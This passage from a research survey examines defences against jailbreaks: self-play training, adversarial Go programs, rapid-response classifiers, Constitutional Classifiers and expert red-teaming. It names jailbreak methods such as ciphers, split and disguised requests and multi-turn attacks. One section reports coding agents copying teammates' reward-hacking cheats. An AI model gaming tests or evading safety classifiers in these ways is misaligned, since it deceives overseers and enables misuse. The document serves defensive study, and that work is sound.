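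Forcing an attacker to make more attempts helps a defender more when the defender monitors for attacks. Suppose a company has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, and closes the account at the first detection. The attacker's chance of going undetected is $0.95^{14}$, or about 49%, for 14 attempts and $0.95^{37}$, or about 15%, for 37. An attacker can reduce this advantage by opening more accounts, or by practising on a similar open model and transferring the result.

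For commercial systems, the closest measure is FAR.AI's estimate of the price of a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, the estimated price was more than 200 times higher for the best-defended systems than for Grok 4.5, a gap that would deter many attackers. The estimate covers whole systems, including their filters and monitoring, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from training on attacks.

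Making a model harder to attack also gives less protection if attackers can reuse a successful attack. If each harmful request needs its own attack, tripling the number of queries triples the work every time. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak makes the extra queries only once, and anyone who gets a copy can use it without repeating them.

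## What happens when AI systems train against each other?

Nasr and colleagues consider it essential to keep finding new attacks during training. A developer can do this by training an attacker alongside the defender, which often protects a model better than training on stored attacks. But in Go, where researchers have tested the idea hardest, newly trained opponents kept beating the defended programs.

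### One round of training

Liu and Jiang had a single language model play both attacker and defender, which is called self-play. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a round that goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
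2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A separate judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The labels become scores. The defender gains points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The attacker also earns points for keeping the original intent of the request.
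5. The training algorithm updates the model so that the moves that scored well in each role become more likely. The next round starts with a slightly better attacker and a slightly better defender.

The harmless requests keep the defender from winning simply by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training each side alone. The defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, but it did worse than the self-play model on most outside tests. The attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

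The method also comes with a theoretical guarantee. Let $r$ be the judge's score for an answer, where a negative score means unsafe and a plain refusal scores 0. The attacker $\pi_A$ and the defender $\pi_D$ play the game

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt and $y_D$ is the answer. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and call the average score there $V$. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so $V$ is at least 0. If some other prompt brought the score below $V$, the attacker would already be using it. So no prompt can bring the expected score below 0.

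The guarantee covers only what the judge scores as safe, and a model that refused everything would meet it. It also holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, and Wen, He and colleagues (2026) say in *MAGIC* that computing one exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

### Going in circles

Two systems can keep beating each other without either getting better overall. Suppose a program always makes the same move in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent trains until it beats the program, then the program trains until it beats that opponent, and so on.

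| Round | Program plays | Opponent trained to beat it plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors |
| 4 | Rock | Paper |

The program beats its latest opponent after every update, but by round 4 it has returned to its original strategy. A developer who looked only at the latest match would see steady success. If the program instead chose randomly among the three moves with equal probability, no opponent could beat it on average.

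Keeping old opponents in training helps because it stops the program from forgetting how to beat them. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and revised the warriors, and a search procedure kept the versions that fought best.

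Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but individually they generalized poorly, beating or tying only 27.9% on average.

They then ran the process for many rounds, evolving each new warrior against earlier winners. The evolved warriors beat or tied a growing share of human-written warriors that they had not trained against. Cycles like the one in the table were 77% rarer when each warrior trained against up to ten previous winners instead of only the last one. Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed varied.

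This is good evidence that training against a growing set of opponents gives broader protection. But the human-written warriors, though held out from training, did not adapt to the systems they faced. Researchers ran the harder test, against adaptive opponents, in Go.

### The opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

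The first opponent won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers added a rule to prevent this, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained another, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group.

KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo plays well beyond human strength, but the new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million steps, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

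The opponent is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training had not produced one, despite years of work and a great deal of computing power.

Wang and colleagues also tested the opponent, unmodified, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an opponent this weak should have won almost no games, so the programs evidently had some of the same flaw.

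One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The opponent's exact style of play transferred badly to other programs, but people who understood the idea could adjust it to each one, which is closer to an adaptive attack than to transfer in the strict sense.

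### Nine rounds of repair

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the newest network. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps, still by capturing a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer training would solve the problem. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained that opponent against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games in each round against the opponent and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play ordinary Go.

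With a modest amount of search, the final program usually beat every opponent it had trained against. The team then attacked it by giving the last opponent in the series one more turn of training and by training a separate opponent that had never played the intermediate versions of the program. The table shows how often the new opponents won, including those that the team trained against KataGo's official networks.

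| Defended program | Opponent | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |

Training the separate opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. At 256 search steps, it learned to win most games sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. But it made almost no progress at 4,096 steps, where the original opponent had won nearly every game against the undefended version. So the nine rounds made attacks harder only when the program searched deeply.

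All the opponents in the series, and the separate one, captured rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human defender. After nine rounds of training against this type of attack, the program still could not handle every version of it.

Another opponent used a different kind of attack, getting KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones at a bad moment. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

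Tseng and colleagues first suspected that the design of KataGo's neural network was to blame. They built a professional-level Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, and trained it purely by self-play. The original ring opponent won 2.5% of games against it without any adaptation. After further training, the opponent won 78% of games against the program using 65,536 search steps per move. The team thinks self-play may be the cause, since playing only against copies of itself puts little pressure on a program to explore strategies that neither copy uses.

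Go should be an easy place to achieve robustness. The rules limit what an attacker can do, the programs are already superhuman, and there are no harmless requests to refuse by mistake. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a program robust. Finding attacks was their bottleneck and took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. They suggest generating varied attacks with less computing, training against a population of different opponents, and building defences that keep learning while under attack.

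### Language models that attack themselves

Self-play for chatbots is newer, and published tests mostly use small open models. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then tested three of them, from the Qwen2.5 family, against three automated attack methods. After self-play, PAIR succeeded 11% to 19% of the time and AutoDAN 11% to 45%. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88%.

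Wen and colleagues argue that using one model as both attacker and defender pulls its parameters in opposite directions. They used separate models and first taught the attacker 20 ways to rewrite requests. The table gives the attack success rates they measured on Qwen2.5 7B, including on the version Liu and colleagues trained.

| Attack | No extra training | One model in both roles | Separate attacker and defender |
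|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 44% | 23% | 11% |
| PAIR | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| TAP | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 30% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up its own strategies | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| X-Teaming | 95% | 90% | 85% |

In the last row, a harmful request counts as broken if any of ten strategies succeeds. Counted by individual prompt, the X-Teaming rate fell from 51% to 43%.

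Wen and colleagues say that their attacker and defender reached a stable equilibrium, where the attacker struggled to find new attacks. The table shows that this is weak evidence of robustness against other attackers. As in Go, a defender can resist the attacker it trained with and still lose to one trained with a different defender.

None of these attack methods supplied the training prompts, so they count as held-out attacks, though some resemble the rewriting strategies that Wen and colleagues' attacker learned. Several revise their prompts after each answer, but the teams ran them largely as published. Nobody redesigned an attack around these defences, as Nasr and colleagues did for the 12 defences they tested.

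Both teams also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. On a set of disguised harmful requests, Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model failed 37% of the time after self-play and 51% after training on stored attacks. Both versions also got extra training to preserve their conversation skills. On a set of older persona jailbreaks, they did about equally well, failing about 11% and 10% of the time.

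Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite on disguised requests. Their 7-billion-parameter defender failed 13% of the time when it trained against a frozen attacker and 20% when the attacker learned too. However, training against the learning attacker produced a more useful model. It answered 95% of safe questions that sound dangerous, compared with 81% for the model trained against the frozen attacker, and did much better on a test of conversation quality.

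Another risk is that a defender forgets old attacks while it learns new ones, which can make training cycle instead of progress. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) store the rounds that the attacker or defender lost and replay them, favouring the worst losses and those replayed few times. After this training, six known attack methods succeeded between 1.3% and 8.8% of the time on four small models, though the paper reports both 5.1% and 10.1% for one attack on one model. Training without replay roughly doubled or tripled the success rates on Qwen2.5 7B.

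These rates look far better than those of Wen and colleagues, but the tests are hard to compare because PAIR broke the untrained Qwen2.5 7B 80% of the time in one paper and 44% in the other. The model with replay also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution. The researchers did not train on the harmful requests they used for testing, and they say stability against future kinds of attack needs longer study.

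*DARWIN* (2026) keeps attacks in a growing pool because an attacker model that keeps retraining may forget strategies that used to work. It trains a separate filter as the defence. A developer can put this filter in front of a different model without retraining either one, whereas each Go program needed its own repair.

*Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026) studies attacks spread over several turns. Self-play cut the success rate of such attacks on a Qwen model by 68.3% and 52.6% on two sets of harmful requests from outside the training distribution. But the attacker in the main comparison was an untrained model, so the figures don't show how the defender would do against one that had trained to beat it.

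### Networks of models that share updates

Models can also train side by side and share what they learn from attacks without sharing the attacks. Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Training Using Diffusion Learning*, connected 20 small image classifiers in a network. At each step, classifier $k$ works out the worst small change $\delta_k^*$ to one of its own images and adjusts its parameters $w_k$ to reduce the resulting error. It then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours:

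$$\phi_k=w_k-\mu\,\nabla_w Q(w_k;\,x_k+\delta_k^*,\,y_k),\qquad w_k\leftarrow\sum_{\ell}a_{\ell k}\,\phi_\ell.$$

Here $Q$ is the error, $\mu$ is the size of the adjustment, and the weights $a_{\ell k}$ add up to 1. For example, a classifier might have the value 2 for some parameter while its two neighbours have 4 and 6. If the weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter, its new value is 3.5. What one classifier learns from an attack reaches its neighbours in one step and the rest of the network over several.

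Cao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every classifier ends up close to the single most robust set of parameters. In their tests on telling 0s from 1s and aeroplanes from cars, a network trained with attacks made far fewer errors under two standard attacks than one trained without attacks.

The proof and the tests both rely on favorable conditions. The proof assumes a simple kind of error function and that all classifiers draw their data from the same source. The classifiers in the tests were so simple that a formula gives the worst change exactly, so the training never had to search for attacks. The tests compared networks with and without adversarial training, so they don't show that a classifier in a network becomes more robust than one that does adversarial training by itself. In a longer paper, *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), Cao, Rizk and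 colleagues consider classifiers that face attacks of different strengths, and they expect this variety to help the group.

Federated learning is a more common arrangement. Many participants, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data and send only their parameter updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers have added adversarial training to this since at least *FAT* (2020), which used 51 clients. The results have been mixed. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) reports a larger loss of accuracy, on both ordinary and altered images, than when one developer trains on all the data. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that adding adversarial training directly seriously reduces accuracy, especially when clients have different kinds of data.

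Sharing can still help clients with few resources. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong and Wang, 2021) presents a way to pass robustness from clients with enough computing power for adversarial training to those without it. Hong and Wang report that the models became much more robust even when only a small fraction of clients trained on attacks.

*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (2021) comes closest to having systems learn from each other's attacks. Each client trains on adversarial examples built against other clients' models as well as its own, to give it more varied attacks to learn from. This extends Tramèr and colleagues' use of attacks borrowed from other models to a whole network.

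It is less clear whether clients that each face a different kind of attack can become protected against all of them. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this as underexplored. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (August 2026) trains clients to resist transferred attacks and to spread that resistance through the shared model. But its clients all generate their training attacks with the same method, so it doesn't answer the question.

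### Agents that copy each other's cheating

AI systems can pick up bad behaviour from each other too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before a cheat was accepted. In one test without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and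 2 after two. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

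## How far does a fix made from a few attacks reach?

Adversarial training and self-play happen before a system faces real attackers. After release, companies also have to deal with jailbreaks that have already worked, sometimes with only a single example. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, so they usually retrain a safety classifier instead. This tends to stop the reported technique and many close variants, but there is much less evidence that it stops techniques nobody has reported.

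### Retraining a classifier from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, began from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They asked how quickly a company could recover instead. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. The company notices a jailbreak that worked. Peng and colleagues assume that it can do this afterwards, by reviewing answers it has already sent.
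2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes many similar ones for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and they made 1,000 attempts for each jailbreaking strategy.
3. The company retrains a classifier that screens users' prompts, using the original jailbreak, the generated ones and ordinary harmless prompts.
4. The company resets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, to keep the refusal rate where it was.

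The last step keeps the classifier from blocking more prompts of every kind, so successful attacks can drop only if the classifier tells attacks and harmless prompts apart more accurately.

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to compare this method with four others. They used six known strategies: prompts that another model refines, requests nested inside a harmless task, appeals to the model to change its own rules, very long prompts full of examples, gradual steering over several turns, and ciphers. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta. Peng and colleagues gave each defence a few successful attacks from every strategy, then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies for different harmful requests, and on unseen variants of the strategies.

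| Method | What it does with the examples | New attacks using the same strategies | Modified strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Retrains the classifier on them | Success fell by a factor of more than 240 | Success fell by a factor of more than 15 |
| Pattern matching | Has a language model write text patterns that catch them | Success fell by a factor of more than 15 | Much weaker |
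| Classifier on embeddings (numerical summaries of prompts) | Trains a simple classifier on the summaries | Improved with more examples | Much weaker |
| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Shows the existing classifier the five most similar attacks | Improved with more examples | Held up better than pattern matching |
| Protective text | Adds wording to each prompt that neutralises them | Improved with more examples | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

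The factors are averages over the three models after one example of each strategy. If a strategy worked 60% of the time before the repair (an invented figure), a 240-fold cut would leave a success rate of 0.25%, or one attempt in 400, and a 15-fold cut would leave 4%, or one in 25. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 25 times would have a 6% chance of succeeding at least once after the 240-fold cut and a 64% chance after the 15-fold cut. The repair is still worth having, but an attacker who keeps trying with a modified strategy would probably get through.

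Most of the benefit came from the generated attacks. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped, but the gains were smaller and uneven. How far the fix reaches therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the generated attacks match what an attacker would try next.

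The fine-tuned classifier barely raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts used in training and testing both came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and Peng and colleagues think the increase was small partly because the classifier had adapted to that collection.

### Variants of old strategies are not new strategies

Peng and colleagues call the modified strategies "out-of-distribution", which usually means unlike anything in the training data, but the classifier had seen an example of every strategy in the test. The modified cipher attack used a different cipher, the modified long prompt was longer, and the modified nested request sat inside a different kind of harmless task. The 15-fold improvement on these variants is good evidence that the repair works beyond the text the classifier learned from, but it doesn't show how the classifier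 would handle a seventh strategy. Testing that would have required leaving one strategy out of training, as Markasserithodi and colleagues later did with families of attack.

Pattern matching and the fine-tuned classifier both did well on new attacks that used a familiar strategy. When the strategy changed a little, pattern matching lost far more of its advantage than the classifier did, probably because a pattern describes what an attack looks like, and a different cipher changes that completely. The classifier must have learned something that depends less on appearance.

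The attacks in the test sets were also not designed against the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a company makes its repairs might design attacks to evade them. Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to get past four filters most of the time.

Even a perfect repair comes only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore think that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, or in which an attacker needs a long series of answers. It would be a poor main defence where one answer could cause a disaster. Rapid response also works better if friendly researchers find jailbreaks before malicious people do, and if the two groups use similar strategies.

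### Keeping up for months

A company has to keep making repairs because the attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak classifier goes out of date. They ordered 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023, and trained the classifier on the first month only. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

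The detector was then retrained every week on new prompts that it had labelled itself, with no new human labels. Each version was trained on the previous version's labels as if they were correct. With the detector wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%. Having people label every prompt would have worked no better.

This works because most jailbreaks in the data evolved slowly. If this week's attacks look much like last week's, the old detector labels them correctly and the new one learns their small differences. The process fails on an entirely new kind of attack, because the old detector labels it harmless and the new one learns that mistake in the next round of training.

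To catch new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak from the request, combines that part with other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor needs no training on earlier attacks, and it found some automated attacks that the weekly detector missed. However, it was less accurate overall. When each system wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the weekly detector missed 0.2%.

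A false-alarm rate of 1% is a serious problem when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak (again an invented figure). In a million prompts, the monitor would catch about 960 jailbreaks and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert human analysts instead of letting it retrain the detector automatically.

The data are from 2023 and cover only jailbreaks that people wrote for reuse in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector. Attackers who kept encountering it would have a reason to change their methods faster, and weekly retraining might then stop working, because it relies on attacks changing slowly.

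### Learning the harmful material as well as the attacks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built Anthropic's classifiers starting from the harmful material itself. They wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is not. A language model used the rules to write thousands of harmful and harmless examples. The team then varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaking techniques.

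They trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's prompt. The other reads the model's answer as the model writes it, predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway through.

Attackers can disguise a request in many ways, but a successful attack has to produce an answer that contains the harmful information. A classifier that recognises that information could therefore stop attacks that nobody has seen before.

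Anthropic tested a first version through a programme that paid outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports got all ten answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grading, for example by producing very long answers that happened to mention the expected topics. This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a usable product.

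A later version was much more practical, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, all using techniques or text changes that had not been used to vary its training data. Some were entirely new, and the team had designed others to beat systems with classifiers. The system blocked more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

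This is stronger evidence than Peng and colleagues' variants provide, because the test included whole techniques that the classifiers had not trained on. But the same company produced the training data and the test, and the attempts were static. The result also covers only chemical weapons, and a classifier can learn to recognize information on that subject far more easily than it can learn to recognize every kind of harmful answer.

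### Repairing what two kinds of attack had in common

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two families of attack that got past it. One spreads harmful material through harmless text so that no single part looks suspicious. The other disguises the answer so that it may make sense only alongside the question.

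Cunningham and colleagues changed what the classifiers could read, rather than collecting examples of both families of attack and retraining. In the old design, one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer, and both families exploited this. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question that led to it. For this they used the ordinary prompt classifier, without special training, and let it read the answer as well.

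Paid attackers tested the old design and three successive new ones by trying to get answers to eight questions. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Jailbreaks that got all eight answered | Ordinary requests refused | Cost compared with old design |
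|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Check on the model's internal numbers, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The falling cost and low refusal rates are clear improvements. The trend in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the last design had been as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The times also suggest that robustness improved. The four jailbreaks that fully broke the old design took an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' account, and the only one that fully broke the exchange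 classifier took 100 hours.

The zero for the third design applies only to the paid programme. Outside it, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for that design using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth design. Anthropic also ran that design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 to measure how many requests it would refuse.

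Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that combine splitting and disguise. It scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. A fix that forces attackers into clumsier methods may therefore reduce harm even when it doesn't stop them. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a method that lowers the score less.

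### How long experts need

Another way to judge a defence is to measure how long it takes to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' systems with the companies' cooperation. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but it took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than seven hours for the second.

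The difference in method matters as much as the difference in time. The experts broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. The second system's developer had evidently blocked the known attacks, at least the easy ones, but not every new attack that a skilled person could invent in a working day.

AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also covers only two systems, which AISI doesn't name and which may come from different companies, so it doesn't measure how much one company learned from its attackers.

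The improvement did not extend far beyond biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company can't repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can switch off the classifiers around it, so a fix can only reach the next release.

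The 2025 figures are already old. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Newer systems have done well since. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, AISI, the US government and others spent thousands of hours testing it, and Anthropic reported soon after the launch that none had found a universal jailbreak. The attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also failed to produce one the following month. These results show that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is hard to find, but Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

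### A repair to a released model

Fable 5 is also a public example of a company repairing a system after one report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the timeline. The model came out on June 9. Researchers at Amazon got past its cybersecurity safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and the government had lifted the controls.

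The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic does not report how often it blocks modified versions of the technique, which would show how far the fix reaches. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, resetting the threshold kept the refusal rate almost steady. Keeping it steady is harder in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about the same code.

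Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to block something attackers could easily have got elsewhere. It did so because the model was off the market until the government was satisfied. But a company that responded this way to every report would end up with a very cautious product.

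Anthropic faces a similar problem in biology, where developing a treatment for a disease sometimes requires scientists to make the dangerous compounds that cause it. Training on attacks cannot teach a classifier which of two identical requests comes from a doctor. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving approved researchers wider access, a decision about users that requires no change to the classifier.

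### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

Anthropic tests its classifiers on its own data, but independent researchers can test the safety classifiers that anyone can download. Many of these score much lower on unfamiliar material than in their published results.

*When Benchmarks Lie* also measured how much worse detectors do under its stricter test, which keeps a whole dataset out of training. The detectors read a model's internal numbers, and their score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 on an ordinary test and 0.912 on the stricter one, which means the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, scores fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

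Part of the reason is that the detectors had learned to recognise datasets. A rule such as "business emails are harmless" may work on the training data, but it fails against an attack hidden in an email. Between 28% and 44% of the detectors' most important features were such shortcuts, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, including a form of adversarial training, did not close the gap. A company that retrained its classifier on a batch of attacks from a single source would run the same risk, since the classifier might learn what that source's reports look like.

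Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open safety classifiers on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts written for the study. The classifier with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts, but it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

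Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the classifiers' training data. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business, which is harder to recognise even for a classifier that has seen neither set. The drop from 91% to 34% therefore reflects both unfamiliar prompts and harder ones. With only 145 new prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 8 points.

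Other tests have the same problem to a greater degree. *GuardNet*, a 2026 study of small detectors, found that a widely used detector scored 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on a set it had not seen. But the second set consisted of plain harmful requests, which a detector designed to spot prompt injections may reasonably ignore. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured this kind of mismatch directly. Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier that Peng and colleagues retrained, flagged 85% of harmful content but only 54% of prompt injections against agents, with about the same rate of false alarms on each. Its training had taught it to recognize dangerous topics, and an instruction to forward somebody's files doesn't have to mention one.

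### Overfitting at three levels

Overfitting means learning the training examples so closely that the lesson doesn't carry over to other cases. With attacks, it can happen at three levels. Suppose the publisher whose chatbot named the murderer when a reader drew it into a role-playing game wants to stop this from happening again.

- **The exact wording.** The publisher blocks the reader's message. Another reader changes a few words and gets the name.
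- **The technique.** The publisher trains a classifier to recognise role-playing games that lead up to the murder. The next reader asks for a crossword in which one of the answers is the murderer.
- **The underlying weakness.** The chatbot gives away the name whenever it fails to notice that a request would reveal it. The publisher checks every answer for the name, however the conversation got there.

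A repair overfits to the wording if it fails when the same technique is reworded, and to the technique if it fails against a new technique that exploits the same weakness. A repair that passes a test on reworded attacks may still fail against a different technique, such as the crossword, because a test can only reveal the kind of overfitting it covers.

| Repair or defence | Widest level with a good result | Evidence |
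|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching, Peng and colleagues | Technique, in its original form | Much weaker once the technique changed slightly |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Peng and colleagues | Technique, including modified versions | 15-fold cut on modified versions; no test on new techniques |
| Weekly retraining, Piet and colleagues | Technique, as it slowly changes | Failed on wholly new kinds of attack |
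| Fable 5 repair, Anthropic | The reported technique | Over 99% blocked; no published figure for variants |
| Rules about content, Sharma and colleagues | Part of the weakness, in one subject | Over 95% of static attempts blocked, using techniques absent from training |
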